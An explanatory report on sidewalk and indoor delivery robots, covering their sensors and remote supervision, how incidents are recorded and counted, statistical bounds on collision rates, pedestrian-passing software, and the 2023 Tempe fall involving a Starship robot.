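# Safety incidents and public expectations with sidewalk and indoor delivery robots

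## What delivery robots are and how they work

A delivery robot is a small wheeled machine that carries goods along sidewalks or through buildings and drives itself for all or part of the trip. Sidewalk robots mostly deliver restaurant meals and groceries. Indoor robots carry plates to restaurant tables or move medicines, lab samples and supplies around hospitals. Most US laws and permits call a sidewalk robot a personal delivery device, or PDD. The company that runs a fleet is called its operator.

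Delivery robots have been a business for a little over a decade. Ahti Heinla and Janus Friis, who had both helped build Skype, founded Starship Technologies in Tallinn in 2014, and its robots had made more than 10 million deliveries by April 2026. Serve Robotics, a US operator, began in 2017 as a project inside the delivery company Postmates and became a separate company in 2021, after Uber bought Postmates. Delivery robots work around whoever happens to be nearby, whereas factory robots usually work behind fences and the people who go near them have been trained.

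### The parts of a robot

Starship's sidewalk robot is a lidded box on six wheels. It weighs 38 kg (83 lb) without cargo and travels at about 4 mph, a fast walking pace, according to Starship Technologies' *Videos about Starship Robots*. The Science Museum Group in Britain has a 2017 example, and the catalogue entry, *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*, lists a hinged lid, a compartment for up to 9.1 kg and a delivery radius of 6 km.

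Serve Robotics designed its third-generation robot for longer days and bigger orders. It can reach 11 mph, travel 48 miles on one charge and hold four 16-inch pizzas, according to the company's annual report for 2025. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that Serve and Coco Robotics, the two operators in the city's pilot program, said their robots go no faster than 5 mph there. States and cities often cap speed and weight by law. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot traveling at 11 mph needs nearly five times the distance to stop that it would need at 5 mph with the same brakes.

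Delivery robots carry overlapping sensors because each type has different weaknesses. Cameras are good at identifying objects but poor at measuring distance. Lidar, which sweeps a laser and times its reflections, measures distance well but is much less useful for identifying objects. Radar measures distance with radio waves, and ultrasonic sensors do so with sound, cheaply and at short range. Starship's robots carry twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensors (which also time reflected light); the 2017 model had GPS and ultrasonic sensors.

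An onboard computer repeats the same cycle many times a second. It first works out where the robot is. Satellite positioning can be off by several meters, enough to place a sidewalk robot in the road on the map, so the software also compares sensor data with a stored map. Starship maps sidewalk routes and crossing points before it opens service in an area, and its robots cross roads only at those points. Trained models then label what is in view. Serve's models identify sidewalk surfaces, intersections, doorways, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and predict where the moving ones are heading. Finally, a path planner chooses a short stretch of route that avoids obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles while still making progress, and the motors follow it.

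Below the planner is a simpler layer, the emergency stop, which needs only the distance to an obstacle, not a label for it. According to Starship Technologies' *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?*, the robot generally slows down for an object beside it and stops completely for one in front. Serve lists "fail-safe mechanical braking" as well as software collision avoidance. In engineering, a fail-safe brake clamps by itself when power or control fails.

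The last part is the network link, which the robot uses to send its position and video and to receive orders and help. Scott (2026) writes in *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ: SERV) Bets NVIDIA DRIVE Deal…* that Serve's link combines cellular, Wi-Fi and satellite connections so that a gap in one does not cut the robot off.

Indoor robots work in much the same way but are built differently. A spec sheet from the reseller Apollo Office Systems describes a typical restaurant model with four open shelves. It is 22 inches wide and 54 inches tall, about the height of a ten-year-old, weighs 112 lb and has a speed of 1.2 meters per second (2.7 mph), which makes it heavier but slower than a Starship robot. It has lidar, depth cameras and weight sensors, and it detects when someone puts a dish on a shelf or takes one off. Serve acquired the hospital robot Moxi when it bought Diligent Robotics in January 2026.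 Moxi also has to ride elevators and open secured doors through badge readers, and it goes into patient care areas.

### One delivery from restaurant to door

Serve's annual report follows a sidewalk robot through its day closely enough to show who decides what.

| Stage | What software does | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of day | Reports the robot's position and status to the delivery apps | Depot staff charge, repair and send out the robots |
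| Order | Passes the order from the app to a robot | The customer orders |
| Pick-up | Drives to the restaurant, waits outside, alerts the staff | Restaurant staff bring out the food and load it |
| Sidewalk | Steers, slows and stops | A remote supervisor helps if the robot cannot get through |
| Road crossing | Recognizes the intersection and the signal | A remote supervisor may assist |
| Hand-over | Unlocks the lid for the right app or code | The customer comes to the curb and takes the food |
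| Breakdown | Signals for help | A worker nearby repairs the robot or fetches it |

Serve's customers walk out to the curb to collect their orders, so the robots don't quite deliver "to the door." Someone also has to walk out to load them. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), EunJeong Cheon and Do Yeon Shin spent more than 120 hours watching delivery robots in two districts of Seoul and interviewed staff and owners at 15 participating businesses. One café owner told them that human riders come inside to collect the food, but when a robot comes, "I have to take it outside and load it myself." In August 2026, Serve previewed Beacon, a countertop device that alerts restaurant staff when a robot has arrived. Staff find out sooner, but they still have to load the robot.

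The division of work is least clear at crossings. A sidewalk robot has no arm, and many US crosswalks give a walk signal only after someone presses a button. When a television crew followed a Serve robot on a delivery in Glendale, California, the robot's message to people nearby was "Push crosswalk button for me?" (Fisher, 2026, *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*). The delivery then relied briefly on someone who had nothing to do with the order. Starship's published rule is that a robot does not cross if in doubt, which is more cautious than a hurried pedestrian would be.

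### The remote supervisor

A remote supervisor is an employee who watches robots over the network link and can steer or stop them. Serve's supervisors monitor the fleet by video and step in at intersections or when a robot cannot handle the conditions. For physical problems, such as a flat battery or a damaged wheel, the company sends a nearby worker, whom it calls a "robot wrangler", according to the Miami Herald's *Los Angeles neighborhoods see influx of 500 delivery bots*.

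Operators differ in how much of the driving they leave to software, even when their robots are similar in size and work on the same block. In Chicago, a person always monitors each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots largely drive themselves and people step in when necessary, according to Audacy's *Delivery robot goes viral after shattering West Town bus shelter glass*. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, and the company's human "pilot" can use the video to guide it. Coco is also using that video to build a model for autonomous navigation, so it may not always rely on constant human monitoring.

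Starship's undated safety page says a remote assistant constantly monitors its robots, but Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) describes them as running "at Level 4 without active human supervision". Level 4, a term from the car industry's scale of automation, means that the system does all the driving within stated conditions, such as a certain area, speed range or weather, and can bring itself to a safe stop without a person taking over. Serve has also claimed Level 4 since 2022, but for robots that finish most tasks alone and ask for a remote pilot or a wrangler when they are stuck. Both companies may be using the term fairly, but neither description covers what a permit officer would need to know: how many robots one supervisor covers, how long a request for help waits, and what the robot does on the sidewalk in the meantime.

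In Seoul, Cheon and Shin found company workers following robots on foot through their routes. The workers wore casual clothes and face masks, and carried a phone and a controller to adjust the route and speed and deal with failures. In the morning, they drove the robots manually to their standby spots. During hand-overs, they hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer struggled. Both districts were government-backed test sites, so the staffing was probably heavier than in a mature commercial fleet. Still, a passer-by there could not have told from the robot whether software or a person was driving it.

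### How many there are, and where

Starship has the largest reported fleet. In April 2026 it reported more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries: the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland, Sweden, Finland, Estonia, the Czech Republic and the United States. More than 65 of those locations were US university campuses, but in June Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would wind down its campus business and move over 1,200 robots to grocery delivery in European and US cities. Heinla called the campuses "closed, controlled environments". Students on a campus pass the same robots every day for years, whereas robots on city streets keep encountering people who have never seen one. In Finland, where Starship says its robots already make about one in five grocery deliveries, people are presumably used to them.

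Serve is a US operator with a more concentrated fleet. In its March results, Serve Robotics (2026) reported 2,000 robots in 20 cities across six metropolitan areas, and by May about 500 of them were in Los Angeles. Carscoops' *Grubhub And DoorDash Are Taking The Delivery Robots Uber Didn’t Want* (2026) reports that Uber, Serve's former parent, sold its whole stake that summer, and that Serve turned to other delivery apps and added Washington, San Jose and Alexandria, Virginia. In December, Serve was expanding into three neighborhoods on Chicago's South Side with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

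However, many deployed robots are not making deliveries on a given day. In the second quarter of 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) had an average of 792 robots making deliveries each day, indoor and outdoor combined, or at most two in five of the fleet. Each was available for about twelve hours. This daily average is a better starting point than fleet size for estimating how often people meet these robots.

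Coco has held its Chicago license since November 2024, about ten months before Serve began operating there. Avride, which grew out of the self-driving group of the Russian internet company Yandex, also runs sidewalk robots in US cities. Indoors, Serve had about 100 Moxi robots in 25 hospitals in May 2026, and a newer version was going into three hospitals in the Chicago and Los Angeles areas that August. The best-known makers of shelf robots for restaurants are Pudu and Keenon, both Chinese, and Bear Robotics of California. They mostly supply machines to restaurants and hotels, so the restaurant may be responsible for how an indoor robot behaves day to day.

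### Bystanders, customers and trained workers

A customer has chosen to interact with the robot and has an app and on-screen instructions for their one task. A trained worker, such as a remote supervisor, has been taught what the robot does and what to do when it fails. A bystander encounters the robot without having placed an order, agreed to interact with it or received any training. The same person can have different roles at different times. For example, a nurse who works alongside Moxi all day is a bystander to the Serve robot she passes on the way home.

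People can slowly learn from experience what training would otherwise teach them about delivery robots. Couriers, cleaners and building managers in Seoul had learned how the robots behaved by meeting them daily, without being told. A cargo driver knew that two came by together at lunchtime and moved his cart aside for them. A facility manager could recognize a test day by the young man walking behind the robot. A security guard dismissed the friendly eyes on the front of the robot, saying, "They can't see sideways. Corners are the problem." Someone visiting the district for an afternoon would not know these things.

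Visitors rely on a lifetime of predicting how people, animals and vehicles move. A person walking toward you glances up, and you both move aside a little. A dog may dart about but generally keeps out from under your feet, and a car holds its line, so you get out of its way. A delivery robot has eyes like a person, is small like an animal and has headlights like a car, but it doesn't reliably behave like any of them. Josh Robertson, the Chicago resident behind the petition to pause the pilot, told CBS News that the robots first reminded him of the droids in Star Wars. Then one came toward him and his family with its headlights on, and he took it for a vehicle: "we instinctively got out of its way".

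That guess was reasonable and turned out to be safe, but other guesses are less safe. Someone who expects a robot to step slightly aside, as another walker would, may find that it stops dead in front of them, because its engineers programmed it to stop for objects ahead. A leaflet distributor in Seoul had noticed the difference: "That thing only goes straight. People go around." For safety purposes, a robot's behavior is unexpected when it acts, or fails to act, contrary to what a person nearby reasonably predicted, even if its software worked exactly as designed.

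## Finding, sorting and counting incidents

An incident is any event in which a delivery robot hurt someone, damaged something, blocked someone's way or forced an evasive move. No US federal agency keeps track of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission suggests contacting the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which says that a slow machine on the sidewalk is not a motor vehicle and refers people to state and local authorities. Counting incidents therefore means combining permit files, complaint lines, police reports, databases, lawsuits, news video and company statements, and the same crash may appear in several of these or in none.

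### Operators' reports and residents' complaints

Some governments require operators to report certain incidents as a condition of their permits. Pennsylvania gives operators 24 hours to notify PennDOT, the state transportation department. Chicago's permit terms require reports of injuries, according to CBS News, and two city departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). These reports cover only incidents that the operator noticed and the permit makes reportable. A duty to report injuries doesn't cover a robot that blocks a curb ramp and forces a wheelchair user to turn back. The reports are also hard for outsiders to check. In March 2026, Josh Robertson was still petitioning Chicago to release its safety data and pause its robot pilot.

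Under the District of Columbia Code's *Reporting requirements* (2023), permit holders must describe collisions and report the number of deliveries each robot completed and the time, distance and route of each delivery. The delivery figures measure exposure, the amount of robot activity over which the incidents happened. Exposure is needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate, and complaint lines and news stories don't provide it.

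Chicago residents can complain through 311, the city's main channel for non-emergency requests and complaints, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026). In 2022, officials expected to check 311 complaints when they evaluated the robot pilot, Supply Chain Dive reported, but the city didn't create a 311 category for robots until December 2025, about a year after Coco's robots arrived. Residents can use the category to report blocked paths and frightening encounters that no operator would report. But they have to know it exists and take the time to use it, and they usually can't tell why the robot did what it did.

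Robertson's petition includes a form for reporting incidents. The form had drawn over 350 reports by December 8, 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and more than 1,000 by the following May. The most common theme in the early reports was obstruction, such as a robot stopped in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. People who find the form have mostly come to sign a petition against the robots, so they are not a fair sample of pedestrians, but their reports describe a kind of event that the official files mostly leave out.

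Police reports sometimes include collisions that newspapers never covered. *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize* describes one such report, which 404 Media obtained through a public records request. A Starship robot had knocked a person down, and the company had offered the victim its insurance information and promo codes for its delivery service. These requests only work if they go to an office that has the report. The journalist Jason Koebler asked four San Francisco offices, including the mayor's and the sheriff's, for reports on Serve's robots, and MuckRock's *Serve delivery robot reports* marks all four requests "No Responsive Documents". This is weak evidence that nothing happened, since another office may have the reports or nobody may have written any.

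### Databases, lawsuits, video and company statements

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that editors compile from published reports, so an event that no outlet covered is unlikely to get an entry. Its entry on a Serve robot that broke a Chicago bus shelter, *Serve Robotics Delivery Robot Reportedly Crashed into Chicago Bus Shelter* (2026), cites a single local news article, and the editors created it more than three months after the crash. If an event has the same causes, harms and system as an earlier one, the database lists it as a "variant" under the earlier entry, so its total is closer to the number of kinds of failure than to the number of events.

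The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with program-written summaries, and errors in them can distort counts. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* combines two shelter crashes, by two operators' robots, into one entry. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) again covers shelter crashes in Chicago, along with one in Valence, and attributes them all to the robots' AI navigation, although Coco attributed its crash partly to a remote supervisor's decision. The most serious error is in OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*. Its summary lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but the explanation below it describes humanoid robots that have not yet harmed anyone, so the monitor classifies the event as a "hazard" instead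 of an "incident". Anyone who downloaded only the incidents would miss these injuries.

News reports also contain errors. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a reprint of a Chicago Tribune story, puts the Serve crash on a Sunday morning. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) puts it at about 4 p.m., and Popular Science dates it to the Monday. Anyone matching reports by date could easily count that crash twice.

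A newer register, The Machine Record, covers only commercial robots and is more open about its evidence. Each case has a severity label, a list of sources, each with a tier number, and a note on whether a regulator or court document supports it. Companies can submit a response, which the register publishes unedited. It still relies heavily on the press. Its entry on a collision in Tallinn in October 2026, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, has four sources, all of them articles. Later articles often repeat the first, so four articles are not four independent confirmations.

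Lawsuits produce detailed evidence, but only when someone thinks a case is worth bringing. Two class actions against robot companies in Chicago concern biometric data, not collisions, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies of privacy violations*. If a company pays a claim early, there may be no court record.

Video spreads faster than other evidence of an incident. In late summer 2026, a woman out running filmed a cluster of Coco robots clogging a Chicago sidewalk, and by the end of that week ABC7 Los Angeles was running the story as *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The video shows the blockage, but the explanation came from Coco, which said that a deployment error had made several robots reroute at the same time as they left their station. Operators' statements are often the only source for causes and distances,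 because operators hold the logs and decide how much to release and how to word it.

### What Chicago's records contain

The Tribune reviewed the city's records for 2025 and found "just a handful" of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles by Coco and Serve robots. A weaker source, AllMind AI's investor-site summary *Convenient ordering option or 'sidewalk hog'?*, gives an exact count of five incidents, along with more than 29,000 miles, nearly 28,000 orders and hundreds of public complaints. The events the Tribune described add up to five if each flipped robot counts separately.

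| Event in 2025 | Operator | Number | Who or what came to harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot "recovered" from a canal, July | Coco | 1 | The robot |
| Pedestrian tripped over a robot, fall | Serve | 1 | A 33-year-old man, by his account |
| Robots "flipped", December | Serve | 3 | The robots |

If the city logged the three flipped robots as one incident, two of the five incidents remain undescribed. Either way, the Tribune's examples mostly involve damage to robots, which the paper thought people had probably caused. Two of the flipped robots were standing still, and the third was making a delivery.

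The man who tripped was the only injured bystander, and accounts of what happened to him conflict. He said he was trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him. CBS News interviewed Anthony Jonas, who also needed stitches that autumn after stumbling over a robot as he turned a corner near his apartment. The published details don't show whether these were two injuries or one reported twice, so there are either one or two known injuries of this kind.

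The canal, trip and flip incidents are missing from the main public catalogue, the AI Incident Database. Its page on the company, *Serve Robotics*, lists three incidents from 2022 to 2026: a robot that drove through a taped-off crime scene, a low-speed collision with a Waymo robotaxi, and the bus shelter incident. All three are striking, but the case of the man who tripped on his way to a bus is more ordinary and arguably more useful to a city deciding where robots should wait.

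### Sorting by cause and by prediction

A list of incidents becomes useful once each has an answer to two questions. One is what caused it, and four answers cover most cases:

- **Faulty perception:** the robot failed to detect something or misidentified it.
- **Intended behaviour:** the software did what its designers meant it to do, and the result was still bad.
- **A mistake by staff:** for example, a remote supervisor steered badly or a depot worker sent a robot out in the wrong place.
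- **Human interference:** someone outside the company kicked, flipped, blocked or stole the robot.

The distinction matters because each cause needs a different fix. Two robots broke Chicago bus shelters within 48 hours in March 2026. The videos look alike, but Serve said all of its robot's sensors missed the glass, while Coco blamed poor light and a remote supervisor's decision. Better sensors would help with both crashes, but better supervisor training would help only with Coco's.

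The other question is whether someone nearby acted on a prediction about the robot that turned out wrong. Acting can mean stepping forward, driving on or standing still because the robot looked sure to stop. Surprise alone doesn't count, since almost everyone is surprised after an accident. The cause of an incident doesn't settle the answer. A robot that works as designed can still do something a walker didn't predict, and one with failed sensors may hit a wall on an empty street, where nobody was acting on a prediction.

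In Tallinn, for example, a Starship robot delivering for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light at about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026. A city bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport, which runs the buses, said up to nine people were injured. Starship said the robot misread the light because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. The cause is therefore faulty perception. The driver had presumably kept going because they expected anything at the curb to wait for the signal. The passengers who were hurt had no expectations about the robot at all. The two companies disagree about whether the robot left the scene before police arrived, which matters for judging the response but not for sorting the collision.

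The doubtful example is from Philadelphia, where a 150-pound Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a street corner at about 7:50 p.m. in spring 2026. She kicked it reflexively. It came at her "like once or twice more", she said, and she walked away with a scratch when the light changed. Avride said the robot had made "minor contact" while "completing a turning maneuver that had already been initiated".

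That explanation could fit two causes. The software may be designed to finish a turn once it has begun, in which case the design needs changing, or the robot may have failed to detect Gordon-Washington when it would otherwise have stopped. She was wearing dark clothes, but Avride says its sensors do not rely on lighting. The repeated approaches suggest that something was wrong beyond the timing of one turn. Her kick came after the first contact, so it doesn't explain that contact, though it may have affected what followed. Determining the cause would require the robot's logs, which Avride has not published.

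The prediction question is just as hard to answer. Gordon-Washington didn't see the robot coming, so she can't have predicted what it would do before it first touched her. Counting a general expectation of not being hit would make every collision a broken prediction, and the question would no longer distinguish between incidents. After the first bump, she knew the robot was there and could reasonably expect it to stop or back away, but it kept coming. The first contact is best recorded as "no prediction", the later ones as "probably broken", and the cause as "unknown".

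Incident records have to allow "unknown" as a cause, because otherwise people tend to record the operator's first explanation. Coco's "deployment error" on the crowded Chicago sidewalk, for example, could mean that either an employee or the dispatch software made a mistake.

### From counts to rates

Tiny Mile delivered food in downtown Toronto with small robots that people steered and that carried up to 5 kg. In December 2021, shortly before a city council vote on banning such robots, Brandon Orr, a planner at an engineering consultancy, wrote to oppose the ban. His slides, *Commentary on Urban Robotics in Toronto* (Orr, 2021), cite Tiny Mile's website for the claim that its robots had covered over 100,000 km with no reported collisions, accidents or complaints.

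Robots that have had no collisions may still have a collision rate above zero. If collisions happen independently at a steady rate averaging *m* per 100,000 km, the chance of seeing none over that distance is e^(−m), by the Poisson formula for rare events.

| True rate | Expected collisions in 100,000 km | Chance of seeing none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One per 100,000 km | 1 | 37% |
| One per 50,000 km | 2 | 14% |
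| One per 33,000 km | 3 | 5% |
| One per 20,000 km | 5 | 0.7% |

Statisticians usually use a 5% cutoff. The chance of seeing no collisions is 5% when the expected number is 2.996, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound is 3 collisions per 100,000 km, or about one per 33,000 km. The shortcut is to divide three by the distance. Tiny Mile's record is thus compatible with any rate from zero to about one collision per 33,000 km. The record also comes from robots under human control that moved at about 4 km/h, slightly slower than an average walker, so a city can learn little from it about faster robots that drive themselves.

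Coco's claim has a larger distance and one event. After its robot hit the bus shelter, the company said this was the first collision with "a structure like this" in more than one million miles of deliveries. The obvious estimate is one per million miles, but a single event is a poor guide to an average. The usual 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end:

- **The worst plausible rate** is the one at which seeing one collision or none would have only a 2.5% chance. That requires e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, which gives m = 5.57. One million miles divided by 5.57 is about 180,000 miles per collision.
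- **The best plausible rate** is the one at which seeing even one collision would have only a 2.5% chance. That requires 1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, which gives m = 0.0253, or about 40 million miles per collision.

The two ends differ by a factor of about 220. The phrase "a structure like this" narrows the claim further, because it excludes incidents with people, cars and cyclists, as well as the one in which a Coco robot ended up in a canal.

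The same method applied to Chicago's five incidents in 29,000 miles gives one per 5,800 miles, with a range from about 2,500 to 18,000. For the one injured pedestrian, the range is one per 5,200 miles to one per 1.1 million. Chicago's incident rate is about 170 times Coco's, but the two rates can't be used to compare danger because most of Chicago's five incidents were damaged robots, while Coco counted broken structures.

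These ranges are calculated as if incidents happened independently. But robots in one fleet share software, maps and dispatchers, so one fault can affect many of them on the same morning, as it did when Coco's robots rerouted together. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than these ranges.

### What never enters the count

The formulas also assume that someone records every event. If one collision in ten is recorded, Tiny Mile's count of zero rules out only rates above about one per 3,300 km. Nobody knows the real fraction, but it surely depends on the kind of event. A shattered bus shelter, which leaves glass on the sidewalk and a repair bill, is more likely to be recorded than a scratch.

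Gordon-Washington spent half a day and made about ten phone calls trying to report her incident. "I think a lot of people wouldn't do that," she said. Uber's support line didn't seem to know that the robots were in Philadelphia. Avride offered to file a report with its insurer, although she wasn't making a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber's cars in the city but not the robots, and a 311 dispatcher suggested the police. PennDOT takes reports from the public by email, but none of these calls led her there. Avride did report the bump to PennDOT, which said it was the first anyone had officially reported in the state.

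Near misses and blocked paths are even more likely to go unrecorded, because they usually leave no injury, damage or claim. When a walker steps into the road to let a robot pass, the operator's records may show an uneventful delivery. Coco and Serve say they review all evidence, including video, when someone reports a safety issue, but people who simply step aside rarely report it.

Chicago's two tallies for 2025 show how much incident counts can differ. Operators reported five incidents, while the petition collected over 350 in its first weeks. Spread over the year's 29,000 miles, 350 would be about one every 80 miles. The petition's figure may include duplicates and exaggerations, and the two tallies count different things, so their ratio can't be used to correct operators' counts.

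Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure for blocked paths, because a robot that waits outside a restaurant for twenty minutes adds no distance but may be in the way the whole time. Hours on the sidewalk would be a better measure. Serve's average of 792 active robots, at about twelve hours each, gives about 9,500 robot-hours a day, indoors and out. An operator could count how often its robots made an emergency stop for a person, or stood still where less than a wheelchair's width remained, and divide by robot-hours. The robots' cameras and distance sensors already collect most of the data needed.

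## Passing people on the sidewalk

Two people walking toward each other usually settle who goes where in a second or two. A delivery robot has to get there by calculation. Operators describe this part of their software only in outline, but university groups publish theirs in detail. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, give a complete example from National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan. Theirs is a research robot, but it has the usual depth cameras, lidar and onboard computer. It passes a walker in five steps:

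1. Detecting: two cameras pick out the walker's body and measure its distance and velocity ten times a second. The lidar covers the cameras' blind spots.
2. Predicting: the software assumes that the walker will hold the same speed and direction, and divides the distance by the closing speed to get a time to collision. A robot and a walker who are 7 m apart and both moving at 1.4 m/s have 2.5 seconds left.
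3. Choosing a side: the destination pulls the robot forward, while every walker and wall pushes it away. A walker slightly to the left pushes it slightly to the right, so the robot drifts toward the side that already has more room.
4. Slowing: the stronger the pushes are in total, the lower the robot's target speed.
5. Stopping: if the pushes cancel the pull, the robot comes to a halt.

Engineers call this a social force model. It began as a way to simulate crowds, and the pushes are numbers in the computer, not physical forces. In one version, a walker's push depends on distance. In another it depends on time to collision, so a fast approach counts for more than a slow one. With the researchers' settings for the time-based version, a walker *t* seconds away pushes with a strength of e^(−(t − 2.5)/0.2), and the target speed is 2.0 m/s × e^(−push/140). If only one walker is nearby and the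 walls are far off, that gives:

| Time to collision | Strength of push | Target speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 s | 0.08 | 2.0 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 12 | 1.8 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 148 | 0.7 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 1,808 | 0 |

The robot hardly changes speed until the walker is about two seconds away, and a second later its target speed is zero, so someone walking toward it sees no reaction for most of the approach and then sudden braking.

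Jafari, Tsai and Liu tested four versions of the software on ten men, with an average age of 22.9, recruited through the university's mechanical engineering department. Using time to collision made the passes measurably safer. Adding a forecast of the next two seconds helped little and did not significantly change the men's ratings. The forecast assumes that people keep going straight, so it doesn't help when someone turns or stops.

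Some sidewalks are too narrow for a robot and a person to pass each other. In *Using Unsupervised Learning to Explore Robot-Pedestrian Interactions in Urban Environments*, Zug, Jäger and colleagues (2024) describe how their robot, Claudi, was on a 1.2 m wide sidewalk beside a truck when someone came out of a building. Claudi is 67 cm wide, which left 53 cm, so the two could not pass unless one gave way.

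### How far a robot travels before it stops

When an obstacle appears, a robot continues at the same speed until its brakes act, then slows to a stop. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rate *a*, it travels a total of v × t + v²/(2a). The table assumes a half-second delay, braking at 2 m/s² (about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) and a flat, dry surface. The last column adds the distance covered by a person who walks toward the robot at 1.4 m/s until it stops. Totals come from unrounded figures.

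| Speed | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total | Gap needed if a walker keeps coming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 mph | 0.9 m | 0.8 m | 1.7 m | 3.6 m |
| 5 mph | 1.1 m | 1.2 m | 2.4 m | 4.6 m |
| 12 mph | 2.7 m | 7.2 m | 9.9 m | 14.3 m |

Starship robots travel at roughly 4 mph, robots in Chicago's pilot at roughly 5 mph, and Serve's third-generation model at up to roughly 12 mph. If someone steps out of a doorway two meters ahead, a robot moving at 4 mph stops in time, but one moving at 5 mph reaches the person at about 2.7 mph, a slow walking pace. At 12 mph, a robot hits even a person who appears five meters ahead at nearly 10 mph.

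Better brakes and faster software both shorten a robot's stopping distance. At 12 mph, doubling the braking rate shortens it by 3.6 m, and halving the delay before braking shortens it by 1.3 m. But a robot that brakes twice as hard also gives less warning to anyone walking behind it.

### When both sides wait

Stopping is the standard safe response, but it does not always end the encounter. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) draws on six hours of video of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. Much like people who meet a delivery robot on the street, passengers there have only their ordinary expectations to go on. One recurring difficulty was what researchers call the halting problem, in which a robot stops suddenly, people nearby stop because it has stopped, and then nobody knows whether to go or wait. Earlier work found the same problem with self-driving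 cars, which seemed to be yielding and then set off just as the other driver did.

A robot and a pedestrian can get stuck even if neither makes a mistake. The distance-based version of the Taiwanese software treats a person standing exactly in the robot's path as a force pushing it back, and its destination as a force pulling it forward. With the published settings, the two forces cancel when the robot is about 1.65 m from the person, so it stops there until the person moves. If the person stopped to let the robot go first, both are stuck.

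In the time-based version, the push disappears once both have stopped, because the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. The robot then starts forward again, possibly just as the person decides to go. People are rarely exactly in line with the robot, and a small offset turns it to one side, so the stand-off is most likely in a narrow space, where the robot has little room to turn.

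Two people can settle who gives way with a glance, a nod or half a step. According to *Robots Among Us*, a study that counted robot and human movements in shared spaces over an hour, eye contact and body language are useless with a delivery robot, and people are unsure where it will move next. Lights, screens and sounds might replace some of those cues. It would be simpler for the robot to move clearly to one side while it is still far away, so that nobody has to work out who should give way.

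A robot may also freeze in a crowd if every path its software can predict brings it too close to somebody, and Brown and colleagues note that robots often brake harshly. A sudden stop protects the person in front but risks a collision with anyone close behind. If a walker is following one meter behind a Starship robot at the same speed and the robot brakes at 2 m/s², the walker reaches it one second after the braking starts. Someone looking at a phone may need most of that second to notice.

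Reversing is worse because people almost never walk backward, so others don't leave room for it. If a robot backs up at 1 m/s toward someone crossing half a meter behind it, that person has half a second to get out of the way.

### The fall in Tempe

On the morning of September 22, 2023, a Starship robot knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant working at the entrance of a parking garage at Arizona State University in Tempe. Much of the public information about her fall comes from the campus police report, Van Buhler's *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (2023), which combines the officer's notes with police analyst Jeffrey Nix's account of the security-camera footage.

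The robot was traveling west on the sidewalk when it paused at the garage driveway. It moved forward about four feet, stopped abruptly and backed up to where it had started. Van Buhler linked this first reversal to a car trying to enter the garage. Another pedestrian then walked in front of the robot, which stayed still.

Soon afterward, Perez began to walk across the sidewalk as the robot set off west again. She told Van Buhler that she had waited for it to pass and then crossed behind it. When she was almost completely behind the robot, it reversed into her and kept reversing as she fell on her back.

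The robot then drove a few feet away and reversed toward her again as she lay on the ground. The evidence favors one blow and one near miss, though some coverage suggests more than one blow. The headline of *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes the robot "repeatedly striking" her. Perez told the officer that it "tried to back into her again", and Nix wrote that it stopped before it reached her. Van Buhler noted that no car was entering the garage when the robot "changed direction the second time when it struck Perez". This could describe a second blow, but it more likely refers to the reversal that first knocked her down, since the robot had already reversed once for the car. After starting and stopping several more times, the robot left, and a car entering the garage almost hit it.

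Perez had lower back pain, a roughly four-inch cut near her left elbow and trouble walking. She declined an ambulance, and a colleague offered to take her to the campus medical center. According to the lawsuit, doctors later found a spinal fracture (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026).

In 2024 a Starship spokesperson told 404 Media that a robot had come into contact with a pedestrian "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle". The reporter pointed out that the police had seen no vehicle at that moment. The spokesperson would not discuss details and said the company's insurer was handling the matter. The police treated the event as an injury, not a crime, and did not cite Starship.

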